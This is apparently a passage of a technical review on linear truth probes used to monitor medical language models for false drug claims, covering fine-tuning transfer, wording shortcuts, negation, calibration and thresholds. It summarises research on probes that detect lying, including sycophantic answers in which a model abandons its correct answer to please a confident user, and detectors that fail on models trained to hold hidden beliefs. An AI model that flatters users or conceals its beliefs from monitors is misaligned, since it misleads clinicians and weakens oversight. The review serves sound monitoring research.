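Vankadaru and colleagues then tried steering the models towards correct answers. They chose which activations to change in three ways, using the neurons that contributed most to the layer's output, the main direction of variation, and the difference between the average activations for wrong and right answers. As controls, they changed random neurons or pushed the activations along unrelated directions. They worked out the changes on 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest.

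Steering the selected neurons changed the model's output by 0.012 on the scale used, compared with 0.008 for random neurons. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.004 difference just includes zero. The probability of a correct answer stayed flat under stronger steering. In 16 combinations of model and dataset, the targeted changes never had a statistically significant advantage over the controls.

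Some of these tests were too small to detect a modest effect. The test portion of machine-generated PubMedQA often had fewer than 50 wrong answers. The exam datasets had far more, and steering showed no advantage there either. But these tests changed only a single layer, whereas Li and colleagues made a general model more truthful on TruthfulQA by changing the outputs of many attention heads across several layers. The failure here may therefore come from the method as much as from the medical models.

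A probe can be useful for warnings even if its signal accompanies errors without influencing the model's answers. But such a signal could more easily stop tracking errors when developers train the model again, because nothing in the training would preserve the correlation.

### What a medical model inherits from its base

*The Truth Stays in the Family* comes closest to a frozen test on a medical model. The study gives each attention head a Truth Score, which is the accuracy on held-out examples of a probe that predicts whether an answer is faithful to its context or hallucinated. The researchers show the model the context, a question and the answer, then train the probe on the head's output at the last token of the answer.

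Related models had similar scores. The scores of general language models correlated at 0.77 to 0.98 with those of the image-and-text models built from them when the researchers used comparable test data for both. When they used different data for the two models, the correlations within the Vicuna family, which descends from LLaMA, fell to between 0.51 and 0.64. The correlation with Mistral-7B, an unrelated model, was 0.04 to 0.08.

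The researchers suggest that heads keep their roles because fine-tuning barely changes their weights. On their measure of average weight difference, related models differed by about 0.03 and unrelated ones by about 1.01. They add that the largest changes were in the early layers, whereas 16 of the 20 highest-scoring heads in one model were in layers 10 to 31. This is a weaker argument than the small overall change in weights, because those layers make up 69% of the model and chance alone would put about 14 of the 20 heads there.

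They then used the base model's scores to adjust its descendants. Each head's output is multiplied by

g = 1 + λ · norm(S),

where S is the head's Truth Score, norm rescales it, and λ sets the strength of the adjustment. Heads with high scores therefore have more influence on the output. Scores from the base model reduced hallucinations in image-and-text models about as well as scores from those models themselves. One of the pairs they examined was Mistral-7B-Instruct and the medical model LLaVA-Med.

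The list of informative heads carries over to the medical model. The researchers trained new probes to score each model and compared the accuracies. A head's truth direction can turn without changing its accuracy, as in the second case of the two-number example, so its Truth Score would stay the same. The result therefore supports refitting a probe on the same heads in the medical model, but it doesn't show that the old probe would work there.

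The scores also measure whether an answer is faithful to its context, not whether it is true. If the context says that amoxicillin treats influenza, an answer that repeats this is faithful even though it is false. The scores would therefore be more useful for checking a summary against a patient's record than for checking whether a drug works.

### Even light fine-tuning leaves a trace

Hidden states can change noticeably after very little training. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, trained two versions of each of five general models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, one on correct answers to TruthfulQA questions and the other on plausible but wrong answers. The training used low-rank adapters and at most 800 examples per version.

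A linear probe distinguished the two versions' hidden states almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.9997 at the best layer of every model. But in a control experiment, training with adapters changed the hidden states regardless of what the examples contained, and a probe detected the change with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer onwards. The first probe may therefore have detected adapter training rather than dishonesty learned from wrong answers.

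The control experiment is the more important result for a frozen probe. If training on 800 examples makes the hidden states recognisably different, medical training on thousands of examples or billions of tokens surely will too, so a developer should expect to recheck the old threshold. Whether it fails depends on how much of the change lies along the truth direction. A small but consistent change in an unrelated direction is easy to detect but doesn't affect the probe's scores. Zolfaghari found that the change caused by the adapters was largely separate from the difference between the honest and dishonest versions, which is mildly reassuring.

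The study also shows a risk in comparing a medical model with its base. If a team takes the hidden states for true claims from one model and those for false claims from the other, the probe could score almost perfectly by detecting which model the states came from. Every comparison therefore needs both true and false claims from each model.

When Zolfaghari reworded the questions, the probe's AUROC fell almost to chance, so the difference between the honest and dishonest versions did not behave like a general truth signal. Steering along the direction gave no reliable evidence that it affected the output, partly because changes large enough to have an effect also made the text less fluent. We therefore learn more from the experiment about the side effects of fine-tuning than about whether a model trained on errors still represents the truth.

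### Post-training can separate one kind of falsehood from the rest

Most medical chat models have been through post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers people like. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found that post-training can make some false answers harder for a probe to catch.

In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a probe trained on one kind of truth generally worked on the others. These kinds included definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences and facts within fictional stories. The probes failed on sycophantic lies, where a model gives up its own answer to agree with the user.

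To collect such lies, Ying and colleagues first asked the model science and mathematics questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test. They then asked again as a user who claimed expertise and favoured a certain answer. They counted it as a lie if the model switched to the user's answer. They paired each lie with a case where the model kept its original answer despite seeing the same question and the same user's biography, so the probe couldn't succeed just by recognising either one.

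They also compared models before and after post-training, training new probes for each. Probes trained on the other kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the 70-billion-parameter base model, but only 0.62 in the chat version. In the 8-billion-parameter model, AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.59. The Qwen models showed a similar pattern.

This seems to conflict with the finding that probes transfer better between subjects in chat models, but Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested plain statements about cities, drugs and words, with no user for the model to agree with. Post-training may make the truth direction more uniform for plain statements while moving sycophantic answers away from it. If so, a probe could pass every test on plain drug claims and still miss an error the model made in order to agree with a doctor. For example, the model might wrongly agree with a clinician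 who writes, "I'm fairly sure he can take the full dose with ketoconazole."

The signal for such lies hadn't disappeared. When Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all kinds of truth and lying together, it did well on each kind. Developers of a medical monitor should therefore include cases in which the model gives in to a confident user in its training data, and collect them from the medical model itself.

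Steering results again differed from detection results. Steering along directions specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers, but steering along the general direction made it slightly less confident. The best direction for a probe that has to work across all kinds of truth may not be one that the model uses to choose its answers.

Ying and colleagues also offer a way to find out why a probe has stopped working. They compared the directions of two probes with a version of cosine similarity that takes into account how the hidden states vary:

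fᵀΣr / √(fᵀΣf · rᵀΣr).

Here f and r are the two directions, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states in the test data. This measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, whereas ordinary cosine similarity explained 56%. Ordinary cosine similarity counts all 8,192 dimensions equally, but the hidden states varied mainly along fewer than 100 of them, so the rest add noise to the comparison.

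The same measure could compare a frozen probe, f, with a refitted one, r, using the medical model's hidden states for Σ. If r is the best possible linear probe, Σr points from the average hidden state for false claims to the average for true ones. The numerator then measures the gap between the frozen probe's average scores for the two classes, and dividing by √(fᵀΣf) compares this gap with the spread of those scores. In the second case of the two-number example, the classes differ along (1, 2) and the frozen direction is (2, −1), so the numerator is zero. If the value is near 1 but the frozen probe still makes poor decisions, that would suggest its threshold needs moving. Ying and colleagues compared datasets within one model, so using the measure to compare probes from before and after fine-tuning would need its own test.

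### An experiment that would settle the question

No study has yet trained a probe on a base model and then tested it, without retraining it, on a medical model fine-tuned from that base model, using drug claims and proper controls. Everything needed for such a study already exists, and it would take modest work for a team with access to the weights.

1. **Choose models with a known parent.** BioMistral and Mistral-7B-Instruct are a good pair because BioMistral's developers trained it directly from that model. The team should also adapt a newer model itself, once with medical text and once with the same amount of legal or financial text. If the frozen probe fails equally after both, medicine isn't the cause.

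2. **Prepare the claims.** These should include true, false and "neither" claims, each with its negation, and near-misses that pharmacists have checked. The split into training and test sets should keep all claims about a given drug together.

3. **Fix everything on the base model.** The team chooses the layer, trains the probe and sets the threshold before looking at the medical model.

4. **Run the same test claims through every model.** On the medical model, the team applies the frozen probe, then the frozen probe with its midpoint moved, and finally a probe refitted on the same training claims. It should also apply the medical model's probe to the base model, since transfer may work better in one direction than in the other.

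5. **Report ranking and decisions separately.** AUROC measures the ranking. For the decisions, the team should report how many false claims the old threshold catches and how many true ones it flags.

With 500 true and 500 false claims, an AUROC of 0.85 would have a 95% margin of error of roughly 0.024. Comparisons between probes should be more precise, because all the probes would score the same claims. Medical Indications alone has 1,727 test statements, which is enough for a test of this size.

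Suppose the probe scores 0.90 on the base model. If the refitted probe scores 0.89 on the medical model but the frozen one scores 0.70, the information has survived but the truth direction has changed. If the frozen probe also scores 0.89 but flags a third of the true claims, only the appropriate threshold has changed. If both score 0.70, the medical model has probably lost part of the signal.

The team would learn most from testing the probe on claims that the model learned in medical training. To find them, the team can ask both models about every claim and pick out those that the base model gets wrong and the medical model gets right. If the frozen probe detects what a model has learned, its scores for these claims should move towards the correct answer after training. If the scores stay the same while the model's answers improve, the probe is detecting something else, such as how familiar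 the words are. The team can also run the reverse check, using claims that the base model gets right and the medical model gets wrong.

Until someone runs this experiment, it is safer to refit the probe after every round of training and check its threshold on newly labelled claims. A developer without enough labels could instead run the medical model's answers through the base model and apply the original probe to the base model's hidden states, much as Han and colleagues' probes judged text from other models. This monitor would be weakest on the drug facts that the medical training added, which are the facts the hospital wanted a medical model for.

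## Testing the probe against wording and new kinds of text

A refitted probe can score well on held-out drug claims without detecting truth. If the true claims in its training data came from product labels and the false ones from a chatbot, the probe may only have learned to tell the two writing styles apart. That would be enough to score well on held-out claims from the same two sources, but it would not help identify false claims in a hospital where one model writes every claim.

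### Ruling out simpler explanations

The easiest check is to shuffle the training labels, retrain the probe and score it on test claims with their real labels, which should give an AUROC of about 0.5. When Mishra and colleagues did this with their medical probes, the AUROC averaged 0.488 over all layers. But the best layer for one model and writing style reached 0.622, which shows how much chance can raise the score when researchers report the best of many layers. A probe that passes this check may still depend on vocabulary, since shuffling also breaks the link between words and labels.

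Replacing the model's weights with random numbers tests whether the signal comes from training. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, did this with Llama-3.1-8B and statements about animals. Four kinds of probe scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on the random model and 1.0 on the trained one. The signal therefore comes from training, but a model also learns during training which words tend to go together, and a probe could be detecting that.

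A harder test is to compare the probe with a classifier that uses only the claim's words, such as a bag-of-words classifier, which counts words and short phrases and mostly ignores their order.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns this comparison into a general scale. The floor is the best score possible from simple inputs, such as the words alone, and the ceiling is the best score possible from everything the model received. A probe then recovers this share of the range between them:

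(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

In one of Garg's experiments, which used small models trained on a statistical task, a probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 on a new kind of data. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe recovered 0.78 of the range between floor and ceiling before the change and 0.82 after it, so the new data contained less information and the model used it about as well. For drug claims, the floor is easy to estimate but the ceiling isn't. Garg also re-examined four well-known studies of language models, including one on truth, and found that the text alone largely explained some of their results but not others.

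Researchers can also remove the wording cue from the test by pairing true and false claims that use nearly the same words, such as "warfarin raises the risk of bleeding" and "warfarin lowers the risk of bleeding". If claims with "raises" and claims with "lowers" are each true half the time across the dataset, a classifier that only counts words scores about 0.5.

Finally, a test can use kinds of text that the probe wasn't trained on. Holding out a medical specialty shows whether the probe depends on specialty vocabulary, such as cardiology terms. Holding out a corpus, a dataset that other people built separately, also shows whether the probe relies on habits in how people wrote the wrong answers.

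### Four writing styles, fifteen specialties and three exams

Mishra and colleagues designed their study to change one of these things at a time. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and paired each one once with its correct answer and once with a wrong option. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then rewrote every pair in four styles, producing 4,000 texts. For example, a textbook question about the causes of right-sided heart failure ended in "lol" in the slang version and became "Most common etiology R-sided HF?" in clinical shorthand.

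They ran these texts through four general models that had not been adapted for medicine (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B) and asked in the prompt whether the answer was medically correct. The probe was a logistic regression trained on the textbook versions of 400 questions and tested on the other 100. Its AUROC rose from 0.733 on the smallest model to 0.802 on the largest.

| Test text | Mean AUROC | Loss |
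|---|---|---|
| Textbook style | 0.775 | |
| A patient's words | 0.728 | 0.047 |
| Internet slang | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| Clinical shorthand | 0.631 | 0.144 |
| Specialties not used in training | 0.753 | 0.031 |
| MMLU-medical | 0.65 | 0.12 |
| MedMCQA | 0.561 | 0.21 |

Changing the style of the questions lowered the probe's score by about 0.10 on average. The drop was 0.08 when Gemini 3 Flash rewrote 100 of the questions instead of Claude, so the result doesn't depend on how Claude writes. Clinical shorthand, the style most like hospital notes, was the hardest for every model. Training on all four styles together raised the score on shorthand by more than 0.12 for Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3-8B, but by less than 0.04 for the other two models.

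These style losses are somewhat too low because Mishra and colleagues used the test questions to pick the best layer for each style. When they picked one layer using only textbook questions, the average loss rose to 0.16. That is the fairer number to compare with the losses on the two other exams, where they also used a fixed layer of this kind. By that comparison, changing the style hurt the probe's performance more than moving to MMLU-medical, the medical part of a broad knowledge test.

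For the specialty test, they sorted 351 of the questions into 15 specialties, trained the probe on seven and tested it on the other eight. Over five random splits, the mean AUROC fell only from 0.784 to 0.753, so the probe apparently works on specialties it wasn't trained on. Mean scores ranged from 0.71 in rheumatology to 0.86 in nephrology, which has a more distinctive vocabulary.

The probe's performance fell most on MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance exam questions, where it was only slightly better than guessing. Mishra and colleagues tested whether the question format caused the drop, since MedMCQA questions average 14 words, while MedQA questions describe a patient. They had Claude expand 100 MedMCQA questions into patient descriptions and leave the answers unchanged. For example, a short question about a bite mark on a forearm became a story about a woman arriving at an emergency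 department after a fight. The AUROC was 0.559 on the expanded questions and 0.561 on the originals, so the format did not explain the drop.

They conclude, by elimination, that the cause is probably how the examiners wrote MedMCQA's wrong options. The models may also lack the knowledge to answer the questions, though this is less likely for Llama-3-8B, because the closely related Llama-3.1-8B got most MedMCQA questions right in Vankadaru and colleagues' tests.

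### Longer answers were more often correct

Another explanation is that the probe partly learned answer length. When Claude rewrote the MedQA pairs, it tended to make correct answers longer than wrong ones. Mishra and colleagues found that a classifier using only word count scored between 0.60 and 0.77 on the rewritten texts, but 0.52 on the original MedMCQA answers.

A cue like this would produce much the same pattern of results. It would remain when the style or specialty changed, because Claude rewrote all of those texts, but would be missing from an exam with its original answers. It would also explain why the MedQA probe scored 0.727 on 100 MedMCQA items that Claude rewrote completely, answers included, compared with 0.559 when only the questions changed.

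Mishra and colleagues checked whether the probe was only picking up answer length by training and testing one on MedQA's original answers, where length was almost no help. It still scored 0.653, so the signal isn't just length. They argue that length can't affect their comparisons because they built all the inputs the same way. That is true of the style and specialty tests, but the main test on MedMCQA used original answers.

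If 0.653 is the right starting score, the drop on MedMCQA is about 0.09 instead of 0.21, and there is no drop on MMLU-medical. This comparison is rough, because the probe that scored 0.653 was trained on original answers, while the probe tested on the other exams was trained on rewritten ones. Training a probe on MedQA's original answers and testing it on both other exams would measure the drop directly. But a smaller drop would not make the probe more useful, since it would come from a lower starting score.

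### Questions from real patients

The study also tested the probe on 84 Reddit questions from the public that verified physicians had answered. Claude extracted a correct claim from each reply and changed as little as possible to make a false version. Word count distinguished the correct claims from the false ones barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.51.

Without retraining, the probe scored 0.695 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.680 on Llama-3-8B, close to its results on the patient-style texts Claude wrote. It scored 0.606 on Gemma-3-4B and 0.542 on Gemma-2-2B, where the confidence interval includes chance performance. The intervals are wide for all four models because there were so few questions.

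This is some of the best evidence in the study that the signal isn't specific to exams, at least in the two larger models. But Claude made some of the false claims by negating the true ones, and the probe tends to classify negated sentences as false whether or not they are true. That bias could have raised its score.

### True sentences that contain "not"

Mishra and colleagues found the bias when they inspected the probe's most confident errors on Llama-3-8B. One question concerned a patient with schizophrenia who was producing breast milk. The correct answer stated that "Bromocriptine is not likely to be the causative agent", and the probe gave it a score of 0.000. Of 32 confident errors they sorted by hand, seven were correct negated sentences that the probe rejected. They didn't measure how often the probe rejects such sentences overall.

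This could make a drug monitor dangerous. If it flags "do not combine these drugs" as unreliable, a clinician may ignore a correct warning.

Part of the problem may be the choice of layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes probes trained on plain factual statements without "not". From layer 4 onwards, they separated true from false almost perfectly on new statements of that kind. But on the negated versions, the probes in layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, which means they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. Probes in the middle layers handled both versions well.

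An AUROC near 0 is more informative than one near 0.5, because the probe must be detecting something closely related to truth. The simplest explanation is that early layers represent whether two things belong together, and only later layers combine this with negation. Paris and France belong together, so the probe labels "Paris is not in France" as true. A drug probe at too early a layer would likewise label "amoxicillin does not treat strep throat" as true.

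Training on both affirmative and negated claims is another remedy, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's drug dataset already contains both. The test results should still list negated claims separately, because if they make up a tenth of the test set, a probe can get most of them wrong and still have a good overall AUROC.

### Evidence strength is different from truth

The strength of the evidence for a claim depends on the research available at the time, and new research can change it without changing whether the treatment works. A drug may work even though its only evidence is one small trial. A well-supported claim can also turn out to be false. Health authorities once had good reason to recommend locked boxes for storing pesticides in farming areas, because restricting access to pesticides had reduced suicides in several Asian countries. A large trial in Sri Lanka then found no significant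 reduction in pesticide self-poisoning among households that received the boxes.

Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, tested whether a probe can read evidence strength. The study collected 45,134 clinical claims from six public sources and graded 20,611 of them as high, moderate, low or very low. It then probed 22 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, including six medical models such as BioMistral-7B, Meditron-7B and MedGemma-27B.

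The paper reports AUROC as a percentage, so its median of 71.8 for the probes is 0.718 on the scale used here.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Bag-of-words classifier | 0.789 |
| Probe | 0.718 |
| Probe, within a single source of claims | 0.599 |
| Probe, on topics not used in training | 0.580 |
| Probe, on a grading system not used in training | 0.520 |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 0.448 |

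All 22 probes did better than their shuffled versions, but the bag-of-words classifier beat every probe, so these results don't show that the models represent evidence strength. Adding the hidden states to the classifier's inputs lowered its score by 0.056, perhaps because thousands of extra inputs let it fit chance patterns.

Tayebi Arasteh also checked how often each method ranked the better-supported claim higher in pairs of claims with different grades. The probes did 8 to 9 percentage points worse than word counts, even among the pairs with the most similar wording. The strictest version of this test, on nearly identical claims, wasn't possible because the collection had almost no such pairs with different grades.

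The probes scored 0.113 higher than a classifier using only length, rare words and hedging phrases such as "may", so they picked up more than those features. But they seem to have learned the vocabulary of particular topics and sources. When Tayebi Arasteh trained them on two grading systems and tested them on a third, they did no better than chance. On unseen topics, their scores ranged from 0.387 for excessive alcohol use to 1.0 for cardiovascular disease. The perfect score is suspect because a claim's grade could be inferred from its source.

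Most of the grades also measure a trial's risk of bias rather than how much research supports the claim. About 96% of the graded claims came from Trialstreamer, a database of clinical trial reports, and their grades reflect how a program rated each trial's risk relative to the others. Because the program based its ratings on text, word patterns may be unusually good at predicting them.

### Medical training made little difference to the evidence signal

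The six medical models scored 0.012 lower on average than the 12 general ones, with a corrected p-value of 0.067. This difference is not reliable, and about half of it comes from the two smallest Qwen models, which scored highest and have no medical counterparts. Medical models scored almost the same as closely related general models.

| General model | AUROC | Medical relative | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
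| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.727 | Med42-70B | 0.728 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.713 | Med42-8B | 0.709 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.713 | OpenBioLLM-8B | 0.717 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.727 | BioMistral-7B | 0.715 |

This is what one would expect if the probes mostly detect vocabulary, because all the models receive the same words. The results by model size also suggest this. Among the Qwen3 models, the AUROC fell from 0.757 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.704 at 14 billion, but a signal that reflected medical understanding should be stronger in the more capable models.

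### Asking the models for a grade

When Tayebi Arasteh prompted the models to grade the evidence themselves, their median accuracy was 22.2%, or 21.8% when the prompt included examples, compared with 25% for random guessing. Six of the 22 models gave no usable answers to the prompt without examples. The probes had a median accuracy of about 47%, and Tayebi Arasteh concludes that the models contain information about evidence that doesn't appear in their answers.

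The accuracy gap exaggerates this. Because 48.5% of the test claims were graded "low", a program that always answered "low" would be right slightly more often than the typical probe. The probes learned how common each grade was from their training data, but the models had no access to that information, or to the fact that "moderate" meant the top quarter of trials in this particular database.

It is fairer to compare the methods by whether they gave higher grades to better-supported claims. The correlation with the true grade was 0.342 for the probes and −0.034 for the grades the models stated. The stated grades therefore didn't help identify better-supported claims here, but the better alternative would be a word counter, which doesn't need access to the model.

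### Separating evidence strength from truth inside the model

In the full collection, a direction trained to detect the evidence grade also predicted truth, with an AUROC of 0.842. Tayebi Arasteh suspected that this was because true and false claims in the collection typically had different grades. In a balanced set, with equal numbers of true and false claims at each grade, the same test gave an AUROC of 0.504, where guessing would give 0.5. The grade and truth directions were also perpendicular.

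This supports treating the two properties separately, but less strongly than it seems. In a space with thousands of dimensions, even two random directions are almost perpendicular. And in the balanced set, even a probe trained to detect truth had a median AUROC of only 0.585 on low-grade claims, with just 34 of them in the test. It isn't surprising, then, that the grade direction failed to predict truth.

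Some labels are doubtful too. The texts about the 395 overturned practices are labelled "false", but the one about pesticide boxes is true as written, because it correctly reports a trial in which the boxes didn't reduce poisoning. These texts also have a median length of 130 words, compared with 9 to 24 for the other sources, so a probe could recognise them by length alone. The study excludes its truth results for high-grade claims because of such differences between sources.

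The main reason to keep evidence strength separate from truth is therefore that the terms mean different things. A monitor should show them separately and should never use a low truth score to mean "more research is needed".

### The dispute over a general truth direction

The evidence-grade study shows that a probe can look convincing until someone compares it with a classifier trained on the words alone. It doesn't show that truth probes also depend on vocabulary. Mishra and colleagues compared their probe with word count but not with a bag-of-words classifier, and researchers disagree about what that comparison would show.

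In *Still no lie detector for language models* (2024), Levinstein and Herrmann argued that truth probes fail to generalise, with negation as a main example. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) similarly found that small changes in wording can make a probe fail. On this view, a probe learns whatever separates the true and false examples in its training data, and there may be no general truth direction.

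Bao and colleagues replied that the problem came from the models rather than the probes. They trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on negated versions of the same facts. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, but worked on four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The type of probe mattered little in the better models.

This is good evidence that negation failures become less common as models improve. But Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low bar for a safety monitor. The negated statements also covered facts that the probes had seen in training, so the test covered new wording but not new facts.

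A second reply is that researchers have trained their probes on data with too little variety. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a probe on TruthfulQA alone. It was 82% accurate on new TruthfulQA questions but only 54% accurate on eight other datasets, where guessing would get 50%. They then trained it on 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task, still excluding those eight, and its accuracy on the eight rose to about 70%. When asked to judge the answers itself, the model was 65% accurate.

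The variety of the training data mattered far more than the quantity, since ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800. The same probe also kept working after Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the model to judge truthfulness, but medical training doesn't teach a model that task.

The result for the 41 datasets supports a general truth direction, while the result for TruthfulQA alone supports the sceptics' practical warning. The two are compatible because, even if a general direction exists, a probe trained on one dataset may instead learn a shortcut that works equally well there. Liu and colleagues' probe also combined the outputs of many attention heads that they had chosen for their accuracy on different datasets, so it may have added together several narrow signals instead of finding one general signal.

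Training on varied examples also helped in the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, where Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their kinds of truth together. Each narrower probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of truth it was trained on, but one trained on a special kind of lie scored about 0.28 on ordinary truths, which is worse than guessing.

The medical results don't clearly favour either side. The small losses across specialties and the scores on real patients' questions support the view that the probe detects more than vocabulary, at least in models of 7 billion parameters or more. The rejected negations and the near-chance score on MedMCQA support the sceptics. The modest loss from a change of style fits a general truth direction, but the link between length and correctness could explain part of that result.

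Whichever side is right, anyone building a drug monitor should draw the training claims from many sources, including the hospital's own text, and hold out at least one source for testing.

### Larger models and realistic errors

The evidence for a general truth direction is strongest in large models, but Mishra and colleagues tested models of at most 8 billion parameters. A probe might therefore do better on other exams and on negated claims if it were used with a larger medical model. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested lie detectors, including two kinds of probe, on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When prompts led the models to lie, all the detectors worked better on more capable models.

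But the probes did much worse on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, which Cooney verified by reading the models' written reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. A probe can therefore improve with model size on one kind of falsehood and still fail on another. Most medical errors aren't lies, though, so we can't infer from this result how well a probe would detect a wrong dose.

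Exam questions also leave out many of the errors a monitor would need to catch. Examiners write wrong options to be clearly wrong, while a model may name the right drug but the wrong dose, or give advice that is correct for most patients but not this one. The false claims in Mishra and colleagues' study all came from examiners or from Claude's deliberate edits, not from mistakes a model made while answering. A team that tests a probe on its own model's mistakes should also train a bag-of-words classifier on the same claims to see whether the probe does better.

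## Setting a threshold and comparing other detectors

A probe gives every claim a score, and someone has to choose the score at which a clinician sees a warning. AUROC doesn't determine this threshold because it measures only ranking.

### Calibration

If a probe is well calibrated, about 90 of every 100 claims it scores at 0.9 are true. A hospital could then base its cutoff on how much harm each kind of mistake does. For example, if missing a false claim does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the hospital should flag every claim with more than a 10% chance of being false.

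Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far the scores are from this ideal. Researchers sort the claims into groups by score, usually ten, and compare each group's average score with the share of its claims that are true. ECE is the average gap, with larger groups counting for more:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) · |t_b − s_b|.

Here n_b is the number of claims in group b, N is the total number of claims, t_b is the share of claims in the group that are true, and s_b is the group's average score. Suppose 60 claims have an average score of 0.9 but 70% are true, and 40 claims have an average score of 0.2 and 30% are true. The ECE is then 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.16. A value below 0.05 is usually considered good.

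Mishra and colleagues found an average ECE of 0.341 for their medical probes across four models and four writing styles. Overfitting, which pushes scores towards 0 and 1, is a likely cause, since each probe had 2,304 to 4,096 weights but only 800 training texts.

Platt scaling is a common way to correct poorly calibrated scores. It replaces each score s with σ(a·s + b), where σ is the logistic function and a developer fits a and b on a separate set of labelled claims. This lowered the average ECE to 0.135. Isotonic regression, a more flexible method, lowered it only to 0.234, probably because it overfitted the small calibration set.

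Only one of the 16 combinations of model and style had an ECE below 0.05 after Platt scaling. Some of the remaining error may be noise, since each test used only about 100 texts. With so few texts, even a perfectly calibrated probe would have an ECE of roughly 0.1 if its scores were spread evenly over the ten groups.

Platt scaling normally keeps the claims in the same order, so it can't correct a bad ranking. For one question about p-values, a probe gave the wrong answer a score of 1.000 and the right answer 0.003. Platt scaling changed these to 0.795 and 0.249, which are less extreme, but the wrong answer still scored higher.

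Calibration also depends on how common false claims are. Half of the statements in Mishra and colleagues' tests were wrong. Suppose a probe calibrated on such data gives a claim a 70% chance of being false, but only 5% of the claims in a hospital are false. If the probe's scores for true claims and for false claims are distributed as they were in the calibration data, the odds that this claim is false are (0.7/0.3) × (0.05/0.95) = 0.12, a probability of about 11%.

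### The best cutoff changes with the writing style

Mishra and colleagues also found the cutoff that maximised Youden's J in each writing style. Youden's J is the share of correct statements the probe accepts plus the share of wrong ones it rejects, minus 1. For Llama-3-8B, the best cutoff was 0.64 for textbook prose, 0.97 for a patient's words, 1.00 for clinical shorthand and 0.04 for internet slang. The exact values are uncertain because each comes from only 200 texts, but the best cutoff varied similarly between styles in the other three models.

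A fixed cutoff can therefore fail in opposite ways. The published accuracy and F1 scores imply that, with a cutoff of 0.5 on clinical shorthand, the probe for Gemma-3-4B rejected 89 of 100 correct statements and the probe for Qwen2.5-7B accepted 75 of 100 wrong ones. The two probes had almost the same AUROC, at 0.613 and 0.623. A hospital that tested its monitor on textbook questions and then used it on clinical notes could have either problem.

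A team should set the cutoff on labelled claims from the text it will monitor. To set the false alarm rate, it needs only true claims, which are plentiful. With 200 true claims, a cutoff meant to flag 10% of them would actually flag between 6% and 14%. Measuring how many false claims the monitor catches takes far more work. If 5% of claims are false, the team has to label about 1,000 to find 50 false ones, and the margin of error on the catch rate would still be about 14 percentage points.

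### A thousand drug claims

The following example is illustrative. It assumes that the scores of true and false claims each follow a bell-shaped normal distribution with the same spread. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is then

d = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC),

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. Mishra and colleagues' average AUROC on textbook-style questions, 0.775, gives a distance of 1.07. If the team sets the cutoff to flag 10% of true claims, the cutoff lies 1.28 standard deviations from their average. The probe then catches Φ(1.07 − 1.28), or about 42%, of the false claims.

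Suppose a medical model writes 1,000 drug claims, of which 50 are false. The probe flags about 21 of the false claims and 95 of the 950 true ones. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged claims that are actually false, is therefore 21 out of 116, or 18%. The same probes averaged an AUROC of 0.561 when transferred to MedMCQA. At that AUROC, the probe would flag about seven of the false claims and the same number of true ones, for a positive predictive value of 7%. Flagging claims at random would give 5%.

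| False claims per 1,000 | False alarms | Caught at AUROC 0.775 | Positive predictive value | Caught at AUROC 0.561 | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (1%) | 99 | 4 | 4% | 1 | 1% |
| 50 (5%) | 95 | 21 | 18% | 7 | 7% |
| 200 (20%) | 80 | 83 | 51% | 29 | 26% |

A probe that is fairly useful for a model that often makes mistakes is therefore almost useless for one that rarely does. As medical models improve, a growing share of a monitor's warnings will be wrong unless the monitor improves too.

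Even a probe that caught all 50 false claims would have a positive predictive value of only 34% if it still raised 95 false alarms. The original probe would reach about the same value with a stricter cutoff that flagged just 1% of true claims, but it would catch only five of the 50 false ones.

The absence of a warning isn't very reassuring either. In the original example, 29 of the 884 unflagged claims (3.3%) are false, compared with 5% of all claims. Longer answers are also more likely to contain a false alarm. If an answer contains ten true claims and false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 65%.

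These numbers are also optimistic, since they hold only if the team has found the right cutoff for each kind of text. If the team kept an old cutoff after the writing style changed, it might flag far more than 10% of the true claims.

### Simpler rivals

A probe is only worth the trouble if it catches errors that simpler methods miss, or catches the same errors more cheaply.

| Detector | What it needs | Extra cost | Errors it tends to miss |
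|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Hidden states, labelled claims | Very little | False claims unlike its training examples |
| Model's own yes-probability | Token probabilities | One short prompt per claim | Errors the model also accepts when asked |
| Token entropy | Token probabilities | Very little | Confident errors |
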